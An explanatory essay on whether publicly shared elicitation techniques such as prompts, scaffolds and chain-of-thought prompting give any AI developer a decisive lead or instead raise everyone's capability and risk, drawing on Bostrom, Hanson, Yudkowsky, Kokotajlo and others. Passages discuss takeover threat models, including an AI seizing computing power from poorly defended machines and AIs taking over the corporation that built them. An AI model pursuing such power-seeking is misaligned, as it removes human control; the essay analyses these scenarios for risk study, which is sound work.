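# When ways to get more out of AI models become public: who gains, and who is warned

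## The two arguments about shared discoveries

An elicitation technique is a way of getting better performance from an existing AI model without training a new one. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training one of the most capable is expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of around $50 million for the computing that went into GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model. Finding a better way to use a finished model can cost almost nothing by comparison. People who find one often publish it, and it often works on competing companies' models too. Researchers who worry about powerful AI disagree about whether this is reassuring. Some think it is, because a discovery that everybody shares puts nobody far ahead. Others worry that it makes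 everybody's models more capable at once, including models that passed their safety tests a year earlier.

### Fixed models, prompts and scaffolds

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. A fixed model is one whose weights stay the same while the way people use it changes. The simplest change is to the prompt, the text a user gives the model. A user might add a few solved examples of the task or ask for step-by-step reasoning. A scaffold, which many sources call a "harness", is software around the model that breaks a job into parts, calls the model on each part, supplies tools such as a web browser, stores notes that serve as memory, and checks the results. Users can also have the model produce many answers and then select one by majority vote or with a program that scores them. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on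 selected examples, changes the weights, so a model being fine-tuned is not fixed, although some of the evidence below mixes fine-tuning with the other methods.

The Game of 24 shows the difference a scaffold can make. The player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A model that writes out its answer from left to right may make a bad first step and never recover. Davidson and colleagues describe Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 scaffold that has the model propose several first steps, judge which of them could still lead to 24, and continue only from those. The same model, with the same weights, can then solve puzzles that it gets wrong when it answers directly. The software visited about 70 intermediate steps per puzzle, which they estimate took more than 100 times as much computing as a single step-by-step answer.

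### Why a sudden jump looked dangerous

People worried about one project pulling ahead of the rest before these techniques existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any human could go on to control the world. He called the position that would allow this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A reader quotes these words in the online discussion of the chapter that Katja Grace opened in *Superintelligence 7* (2014).

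In this argument, a lead is how far ahead one actor is in clock time, and how much it matters depends on how fast capability is growing. If the climb from roughly human ability to something vastly greater takes several years, rivals who started a few months behind the leader are climbing too, and they can copy, buy or steal what they lack. If the climb takes days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough for the first project to finish before the second has begun.

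Grace's group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of total output. He also thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant firm than to let it take over everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. *Locality of AI Transition*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is more sceptical about the jump itself. The group found none of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing enough to raise its likelihood above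 the extremely low base rate for technologies in general.

### Does progress stay in one place?

A jump gives an advantage only while its benefits stay with the project that made it. This was a central issue in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected it as a book. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

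Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he directed a skilled team towards that goal. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users, and no single team can produce them all.

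Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information narrow it because rivals copy whatever works best, and shared standards make the leaked information easier to use. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more evenly than those from earlier revolutions in the history of life mainly because information leaked much more easily by then, and he took this as a good sign for the future.

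Yudkowsky accepted the listed factors and added others. He gave the most weight to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. In his view, this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. He thought an AI that rewrites itself would have this property to an extreme degree. The later essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours. He conceded that more than one actor can use a good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that seized computing power from poorly defended machines could keep others from using it. He also expected less sharing among competitors who believe they are racing for a single prize.

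An elicitation technique looks much more like Hanson's leaky information than Yudkowsky's captured hardware, although neither man was writing about prompts or scaffolds, which hardly existed in this form in 2008. A prompt is text and a scaffold is a computer program, so one company's use of either doesn't limit another's. A better prompt also doesn't, by itself, start a cycle in which the model keeps improving its own weights.

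### The optimist argument

Applied to elicitation techniques, Hanson's point about leaks gives the following argument.

1. A new elicitation technique costs little to apply, compared with training a new model.
2. The technique soon becomes public, because its discoverers publish it or because others work it out.
3. It works on rivals' models as well as on the model for which someone first devised it.
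4. Competitors therefore soon gain about as much as the discoverer, and nobody gets a lasting lead from the technique, let alone a decisive strategic advantage.

Davidson and colleagues provide well-known estimates for the first premise. They surveyed what they call post-training enhancements, which range from prompts and scaffolds to fine-tuning on better data. They compared these techniques by estimating how much more training compute (the total amount of calculation in training) would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some benchmark score with a technique, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 on the HumanEval programming problems when GPT-3.5 used LATS, a scaffold that tests its code and searches among alternatives, and GPT-4 had an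 ordinary prompt containing a few examples. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, so the gain is more than 10.

Most of the techniques in the survey scored above 5 and many scored above 20, while the extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training run. Several of the largest figures came from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. The techniques below don't change the weights, so they are more relevant to fixed models.

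| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer, against a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on the SuperGLUE language tests, about 2 on two other benchmarks | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step prompting | About 9 on several benchmarks, less on many others | About 10 times |
| LATS scaffold | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
| Tree of Thoughts scaffold | No estimate, for lack of data | About 100 times |

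These techniques need no training, but they make each use of the model more expensive. For one person with one hard problem, even a hundredfold increase is negligible compared with the cost of a training run, but it would noticeably raise expenses for a company answering millions of questions a day.

The measure has serious limits, most of which Davidson and colleagues point out. They ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers by other researchers, who had reasons to choose benchmarks on which their methods did well. A high ratio can also mean that bigger training runs do little to improve results on a particular test. The estimate for step-by-step prompting is inflated because it relies on a comparison with a large Google model that had too little training for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from more recent models, they found much smaller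 gains. The ratio has no meaning for jobs that no bare model can do, such as running laboratory equipment. Gains from several techniques probably do not multiply when the techniques are combined. The figures are best read as a rough record of what researchers achieved with models from about 2020 to 2023, and they cannot be assumed to hold for current ones.

The cost figures also leave out human labour. One method in the survey relied on 800,000 separate human judgements, which at five seconds each would take more than a thousand hours. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a technique takes little computing power to apply once somebody has found it, but provides much less information about the resources needed to find it. This is nearly enough for the optimist argument, because a rival who reads about a technique does not have to repeat the search.

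### The pessimist argument

The pessimist keeps the first three premises and adds one about the order of events.

1. A new elicitation technique costs little to apply, soon becomes public and works on many companies' models.
2. Developers tested and released the models now in use before the technique existed, and judged them by what they could do with older techniques.
3. When the technique spreads, the capability of all these models therefore rises at once, to a level at which nobody has judged them.

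The ability that such a technique brings out was in some sense already in the model. Ability that existing models have but that nobody has yet drawn out is called capability overhang. Davidson and colleagues similarly concluded from their survey that measurements of a model's dangerous capabilities are a lower bound on what is possible. They also noted that few actors can afford to train a leading model but many more can afford to enhance one, and that rules aimed at large training runs would miss the enhancement altogether. A company that runs its model on its own computers can at least watch how customers use it and restrict access. The release of an open-weight model cannot be undone, because anyone can download the weights.

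Yudkowsky had stated the fear of spreading knowledge most starkly a year earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He argued that humanity cannot simply decide against building AGI, because the chips that run AI are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. In his account, five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can, and over time "increasingly weak actors" with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power will join them. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only postpone this. A careful developer who builds a weak and safe system does not solve the problem either, because somebody less careful will build a stronger one some months later.

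Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors, so they are better read as an illustration than as a forecast. His claim is also about the knowledge needed to build AGI, and a better scaffold gives nobody AGI unless the model inside it is already close. Only the mechanism carries over to elicitation techniques: published knowledge steadily reduces the resources an actor needs to do a given amount of harm.

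Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for a jump confined to one project is compatible with his 2022 argument that many actors will have dangerous capability, because the two concern different timescales. A two-year lead is much longer than a takeoff of weeks or hours, so the leader could have time to act before the others catch up. *AGI Ruin* argues that the leader must use that time to stop everyone else from building an unsafe system, because the others will catch up.

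### How both conclusions can hold

The optimist's conclusion is about the gaps between competitors, while the pessimist's is about how capable they all are. Suppose that three companies' models score 9, 8 and 6 on some scale of dangerous ability, and that serious harm becomes possible at 10. A shared technique adds 3 points to each, raising the scores to 12, 11 and 9. The leader is still one point ahead of the second company and three ahead of the third, but two models are now above 10, where none was before.

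Many actors may be able to do great damage even in a world where none can dominate. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a dominant actor might have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

Both arguments can fail, however. The optimist's argument depends heavily on publication, so it fails if a company keeps its discoveries secret, a case that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has modelled. It also assumes that a technique helps everyone about equally. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more than smaller ones, and that some techniques work only above a certain size, so a published discovery could still widen the leader's advantage. The pessimist has to show that the gain is large enough, and in the right kind of task, to push a released model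 past a dangerous level. Many techniques are narrow, such as giving a model a calculator, which helps it with arithmetic and little else. A general rise in benchmark scores does not by itself show that a model has become more dangerous.

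## What a shared discovery does to a lead and to risk

In the example of the three companies, a shared technique added 3 points to every score, so the gaps between them stayed the same. In practice, the same gap can amount to a lead of fewer months once progress speeds up, and a technique may help strong models more than weak ones, or the reverse. The danger may also depend mainly on how many actors can do serious harm, regardless of who is ahead. Researchers have proposed simple models of each of these effects, though not with prompts or scaffolds in mind. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

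### How a lead of months could be decisive

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to defend Bostrom's worry without relying on a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who expect this kind of growth, called a soft takeoff, usually expect many projects to share in it through trade and copying, so that none gets far ahead. Kokotajlo accepted the growth but disputed the conclusion. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he treated whether it would use that ability as a separate question.

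He argued from history that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would have overwhelmed the combined armies of 1910. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have taken over the world, although none ever got that far ahead. If progress runs ten times faster, three years should bring as much change as 30 did before, and if it runs a hundred times faster, 0.3 years should be enough. He thought leads of 0.3 to 3 years were not unusual for technology projects.

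Kokotajlo described a small model to show how one project could keep such a lead. Each project discovers ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most usable ideas, even if the rest of the world together discovers far more. If that project also adds slightly more to its hoard each month than the runner-up does, its lead grows.

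He expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common, because companies would still be made up of people. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union needed four more years to make its own. He also didn't expect a secretive project to run out of money quickly. By his account, the AI company DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

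In the scenario near the end of the essay, the leading companies stop publishing their discoveries, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Spying, sales and leaks then cut the lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates this with 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that pace, six months correspond to 5 to 50 years. His historical argument requires 30 years, so by his own reasoning the scenario works only if progress is at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

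### Why the lead shrinks by itself

Many readers attacked the claim that a project could keep its lead for several years. According to Kokotajlo, none of them caught the real mistake, which he noticed himself a few months later. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, online by January 2021, explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. The first is the number of ideas that the leader has and the rival lacks. The second is the time the rival will need to get as many ideas as the leader has now, which depends on how fast the rival is gaining ideas.

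Suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 10 a month, so its lead is three months. If progress then speeds up everywhere and the rival gains 100 a month, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of nine days. Even if the leader has meanwhile extended the gap to 50 ideas, it is only 15 days ahead. It would need a gap of 300 to be three months ahead.

Whether this happens depends on where the speed-up comes from. If all projects keep their discoveries secret, each one accelerates through its own research. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that drive onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If instead only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and 90 percent from public discoveries, most of the acceleration is like a strong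 wind that pushes both cars equally. The first car still pulls away slightly in metres, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". A calculation suggests that a firm with a three-year lead faces the same problem on either measure. If the world produces 100 ideas a year at the old pace, a decisive lead of 30 years amounts to 3,000 ideas. At ten times the pace, a decisive lead is three years, which is still 3,000 ideas. A firm that was three years ahead before the speed-up leads by only 300 ideas, and it must increase that lead tenfold while its rivals benefit from the same public research. Kokotajlo reached the same result in terms of time. He concluded that, for a project that produces only a small part of general progress,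 keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

Both the discoverer and its rival can use a published elicitation technique. The optimist argument relied only on the claim that sharing a technique does not lengthen anyone's lead. Kokotajlo's correction supports the stronger claim that existing leads shrink if shared techniques speed up research, for instance because researchers use AI systems to do it, since older secrets are then worth less time than before. This is less welcome to those who, like Yudkowsky, want the leader to use its lead to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer nine days ahead has much less time for safety testing than one three months ahead.

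The model assumes that all ideas are equally valuable and that rivals can use a public idea as soon as it appears. But it lets rivals rediscover an idea that was kept secret, as they did within months of OpenAI releasing its reasoning model o1 without publishing the method.

### What survives the retraction

Kokotajlo kept part of his position. In the review he still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that an AI project could plausibly start with such a lead. He also thinks a single corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years.

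He gives no calculation for the 30 percent, but a rough one shows why the share matters so much. Assume that discoveries come at a steady pace for three years, and that one firm hides all of its own while everybody else publishes everything. If that firm makes 30 percent of all discoveries, it ends up about 1.3 years ahead, because the others, who make the remaining 70 percent, would need that long to match what it has hidden. If it makes 3 percent, it ends up about five weeks ahead. The first figure is within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, and the second is well below it.

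Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes, agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think the same of companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a corporation that takes over the United States government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, not one that fights it. AIs that the corporation had built or bought would probably have taken over the corporation first.

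One commenter thought the correction only adjusted the time margins and left the core claim intact. Kokotajlo replied that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but that his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because widely distributed progress works against any single leader.

Another commenter pointed out that leaks and spying depend on social arrangements, which may not speed up as much as technology does. If a secret lasts as long as it does today while discoveries come ten times faster, a project can accumulate ten times as many secrets before they get out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

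Another objection was that early discoveries in a field are usually easier than later ones, and that projects work on different things. One project might therefore have an overwhelming lead in a single important capability and only average ability elsewhere, which counting ideas would not show. This matters for elicitation because many techniques help with only one kind of task, so a company could publish dozens of unimportant techniques while keeping the important one secret.

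### The access effect and the performance effect

Kokotajlo's model does not show whether a given discovery helps a strong project more than a weak one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) studied a related problem, the falling cost of training, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms both lowered the cost.

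They describe the situation at any one time by the formula p = f(i). Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute, p is the performance of the resulting model on some direct measure such as test accuracy, and f stands for the current state of hardware and algorithms. Technical progress raises f, so that the same investment buys more performance than before:

f at time t + 1, applied to i, is greater than f at time t, applied to i.

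As a result, a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given investment also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, both effects describe the same movement of the curve, the access effect as a shift to the left and the performance effect as a shift upwards.

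Suppose a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each spend a constant amount on training, and some ability appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. At first nobody's model has it. As f rises, the large developer reaches that level first, then the company, then the individual, by which time the large developer's models are far beyond it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that abilities spread to more and more actors while the biggest investors stay ahead, and that these investors will usually be the first to encounter dangerous abilities. In practice they have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap further.

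The leader's advantage can fade where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Further progress is worth almost nothing to whoever has the best program, but it still lets everybody else reach the same accuracy for less money. Ceilings can also be practical, as with a device that obeys a fixed set of spoken commands and does not become more useful when its software learns to recognise rarer words. But where only relative performance counts, a tiny remaining advantage can be very profitable. In algorithmic trading, for example, a marginally faster program can exploit small price differences before its competitors do.

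### What carries over to elicitation

An elicitation technique leaves i unchanged, so the formula does not apply directly, but the two effects have close counterparts. With a better scaffold, an older or cheaper model may do what only the best model could do before (an access effect), and the best model may do things that no model could do before (a performance effect).

A better training method has no effect until somebody pays for a new training run, whereas a better scaffold can improve models that people already use. A better scaffold can also benefit more actors. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that actors can use only the AI models they train themselves. They later drop this assumption because companies sell access to their models over the internet and some developers publish the weights. Such access is the normal case for elicitation, where the relevant expense is the cost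 of each answer.

The basic model also assumes that everyone has equal access to improvements. This was already doubtful for training methods in 2023. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4. Companies can keep scaffolds secret too. If they do, the discoverer gets the performance effect while others wait for the access effect.

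Even when everyone can use a technique, we can't tell from the formula who gains most. Pilz and colleagues draw their curves only to explain the concepts and make no claim about the slopes. A simple calculation gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model must get all of them right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability s finishes the job with probability s²⁰. Now suppose a new scaffold checks each step and halves the error rate. A model that got 98 percent of steps right now gets 99 percent right, and its chance of finishing the job rises from 67 to 82 percent. The table adds two weaker models, a shorter job and a longer one.

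| Success per step | 5-step job | 20-step job | 200-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% to 99% | 90% to 95% | 67% to 82% | 2% to 13% |
| 90% to 95% | 59% to 77% | 12% to 36% | Below 0.01% before and after |
| 70% to 85% | 17% to 44% | 0.1% to 4% | Practically zero before and after |

On the 5-step job the weakest model gains most, because the strongest has little room left to improve. On the 20-step job the middle model gains most. It narrows the strongest model's lead over it from 55 to 46 percentage points and extends its own lead over the weakest from 12 to 32. On the 200-step job only the strongest model gains anything useful, so a technique that everybody shares increases its lead. Whether competitors gain about as much as the discoverer, as the optimist claims, therefore depends on the job and on where each model starts.

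Real models are more complicated than this, in ways that probably favour the stronger ones. Their errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the problem will make related errors at many steps. A scaffold that has the model check its own work may halve the error rate of a good model and do nothing for a poor one that cannot recognise its mistakes. This would fit Davidson and colleagues' finding that larger models often benefit more.

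Percentage points are also a poor guide to danger. A 4 percent chance of success per attempt is useless to a company that sells a reliable service. But someone who can make 50 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has about an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Before the technique, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts with the weakest model was about 4 percent. The access effect can therefore matter a great deal for tasks where a failed attempt does little harm to the person trying and success is easy to recognise, even though the weak model remains far behind.

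### How many actors can do serious harm

The calculations so far have been about what each actor can do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what happens when too many actors can do something terrible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

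Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a harmful technology that does not by default destroy civilization, partly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to produce. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists, and before long inventive students, would make the same discovery. Governments could not realistically get rid of all the glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

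Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are involved. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

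Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideas and procedures, so in principle a prompt or a scaffold could be a black ball. His most relevant category is the Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still fall into this category. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could produce a germ in a year that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

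The risk of a disaster rises with the number of actors who have a dangerous capability, even if none of them gains a lead over the others. If each actor independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster over a certain period, the chance of at least one disaster among n actors is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For five actors, this is 4.9 percent. If a published technique increases the number of capable actors to 50, the chance rises to 39.5 percent, and with 500 actors it would be above 99 percent.

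This result depends heavily on the assumption that the actors' risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that the capability can cause a disaster at all, and that if it can, each actor has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A single actor's risk is still 1 percent, but the total now rises from about 4 percent with five actors to only about 10 percent with 50, because no actor can cause a disaster if the capability can't. Additional actors add less to the total risk when more of the uncertainty is about the technology itself.

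Giving every actor the same 1 percent risk is also unrealistic. The first five might be large companies with security departments, and the next 45 might be more reckless, less competent or both. The risk also depends on defences. If these cut the risk per actor from 1 to 0.1 percent by the time the technique spread, 50 actors would create the same total risk as the original five. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could help by using their stronger models to find security flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design.

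Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so devastating civilisation might take one malicious person or many thousands. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the group shrinks it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is a tenth of a range three orders wide and a twentieth of one six orders wide. If the number of people needed falls outside that narrow band, halving the group makes no difference, because either there were already too few malicious people or there are still enough.

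### Objections to the vulnerable world hypothesis

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to picturing invention as a blind draw from an urn. Engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map which lines of work lead towards dangerous inventions and identify the black balls before anyone draws them. Bostrom had partly allowed for this. He suggested that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, and he recommended slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. A map would probably be of limited use for elicitation techniques, because the same scaffold can help a model repair software or attack it, depending on the model and the user's purpose.

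Ćirković's other objection is that Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual too much as a fixed group. He argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise a significant part of it. Bostrom's general remedy is extremely effective preventive policing within states combined with strong global governance, and he describes a world in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound. If oppression drives people towards mass destruction, such surveillance could enlarge the group it is supposed to stop. Ćirković nevertheless presents his proposals more as additions to Bostrom's framework than as criticisms of it.

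A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom's hypothesis, replied that his claim about surveillance is conditional: mass surveillance would be necessary if there were a biological black ball with which one malicious act could kill billions. The claim is often read instead as a policy recommendation for the present. Bostrom himself makes the case for surveillance roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A person can therefore accept his reasoning about numbers of actors and still reject surveillance, either because the hypothesis seems unlikely or because a less burdensome defence would do.

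*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such ruin is extremely unlikely even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen sees the two hypotheses as ends of a range and thinks that where people fall on it explains much of their disagreement about the risks of AI and biology. He believed in a friendly world for most of his life, but the possibility of a vulnerable one has made him doubt whether open, aggressive basic research will always be a good policy.

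Nielsen also changed his mind about what makes a simple method of mass destruction possible. He concluded that it depends partly on accidental facts about the world, and not only on the laws of physics and the technology of the time, as he had first thought. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can produce antibodies against it. Similarly, a published scaffold that helps models find security flaws creates far fewer capable attackers if the owners of the software have already repaired those flaws.

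## Step-by-step prompting, 2020 to 2022

One of the simplest elicitation techniques is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its working before it answers. Anyone who can type can use it, and people discussed it openly from the start. They found it only after OpenAI had finished, tested and begun offering GPT-3, the first model on which it worked well. The case therefore bears on both the optimist and pessimist arguments.

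### Discovery in a game

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (weights), in a paper in May 2020 and soon let selected outsiders use it. Many people without direct access used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which players type what their character does and the model writes what happens next.

According to the paper, GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. In July 2020 early users found a way round this. *Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021), by a pseudonymous writer who was experimenting with GPT-3 at the time, describes how users set up a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through a problem step by step. The model could then solve problems that it got wrong when asked only for the answer.

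Gwern also keeps a reading list on the technique, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, which includes some of the first examples. Anonymous players on 4chan, an internet forum, asked questions of Holo, a wise wolf from a series of Japanese novels, and gave arithmetic problems to a character from a video game. On 17 July 2020, a Twitter user reported that a prompt could also teach GPT-3 to try possible answers one at a time and check each. In April 2026, *The Atlantic* traced the technique to the same forum. One player there thought it made sense to talk to the model like a person because it was built on human language, according to *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of the article. Accounts that begin with the academic papers of 2022 date the discovery a year and a half too late.

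In the same year Zachary Robertson, then a young computer enthusiast, published *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020). He got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, treating the sum as the first number plus the sum of the rest. He divided the work among separate runs of the model, so his method was closer to a scaffold than a single prompt. It was slow, and he presented it only as a proof of concept. He called the idea unoriginal and thought any patient reader could reproduce the results in an hour.

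Gwern mentions that EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, then rediscovered the technique, followed by several academic groups. In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell tried the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on a simple arithmetic problem, but did not measure how much it helped across a set of problems. That year, Nye and colleagues trained models to predict a computer program's output by first writing down the intermediate results, line by line, on what they called a scratchpad. Researchers had been training models on written-out solutions since at least 2017, but the players discovered that a finished model could produce such solutions on request.

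The technique got its usual name in January 2022, when a team at Google published a systematic study of it. In May, a team from the University of Tokyo and Google reported that the sentence "Let's think step by step" alone was often sufficient. People still disagree about whether the technique's slow spread delayed the field.

### Why written steps help

A model asked to multiply 23 by 47 can try to give the answer, 1,081, immediately, or it can first write out that 20 × 47 is 940 and 3 × 47 is 141, and then add the two. Each step is easier than the whole problem, and the earlier results remain in the text, where the model can use them. Gwern points out that models such as GPT-3 have no other working memory that lasts from one word to the next. He speculates that they don't write out their steps unprompted because people rarely do so in the texts the models learned from.

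Gwern also gives a calculation like the earlier one for jobs of several steps. If writing out its working raises a model's success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent, the share of five-step problems it solves rises from about 60 to about 95 percent. He estimates that the same improvement with a plain prompt might take a model more than ten times larger.

This toy model explains only some of the mistakes that real models make. In the Google study, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, one of the company's language models. In 46 percent, the working was almost right, with a single missing step or a small slip such as an arithmetic error, which fits the picture of one bad step spoiling the result. In the other 54 percent, the working was incoherent or based on a misunderstanding of the problem,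 so better arithmetic would not have corrected the answer.

Wei and colleagues also tested other explanations for the improvement. A model that writes more text does more computing before it reaches the answer, so they had models write a row of dots in place of the steps. This worked no better than a plain prompt. The steps might also make relevant facts easier for the model to access, in which case they should help even when written after the answer, but they did not. Having the model write only an equation first helped with problems of one or two steps but did little for harder ones. Both the content of the steps and their position before the answer therefore seem to matter.

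### What the experiments measured

In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues gave each model eight solved problems, followed by a new one. The ordinary prompt showed only the final answers to the solved problems, while the chain-of-thought prompt also included a few sentences of working for each. On GSM8K, a set of primary school math word problems, PaLM, Google's largest model at 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9 percent with the ordinary prompt and 56.9 percent with the chain-of-thought prompt. (Some accounts give the second figure as 58.1.) The previous record was 55 percent, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a second model that checked its answers.

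The exact wording of the examples mattered little. Three of the researchers independently wrote out the reasoning steps, one of them also in a terser style, and every version beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin. The type of problem mattered much more. The largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, but on problems that take a single step, scores rose only slightly or fell.

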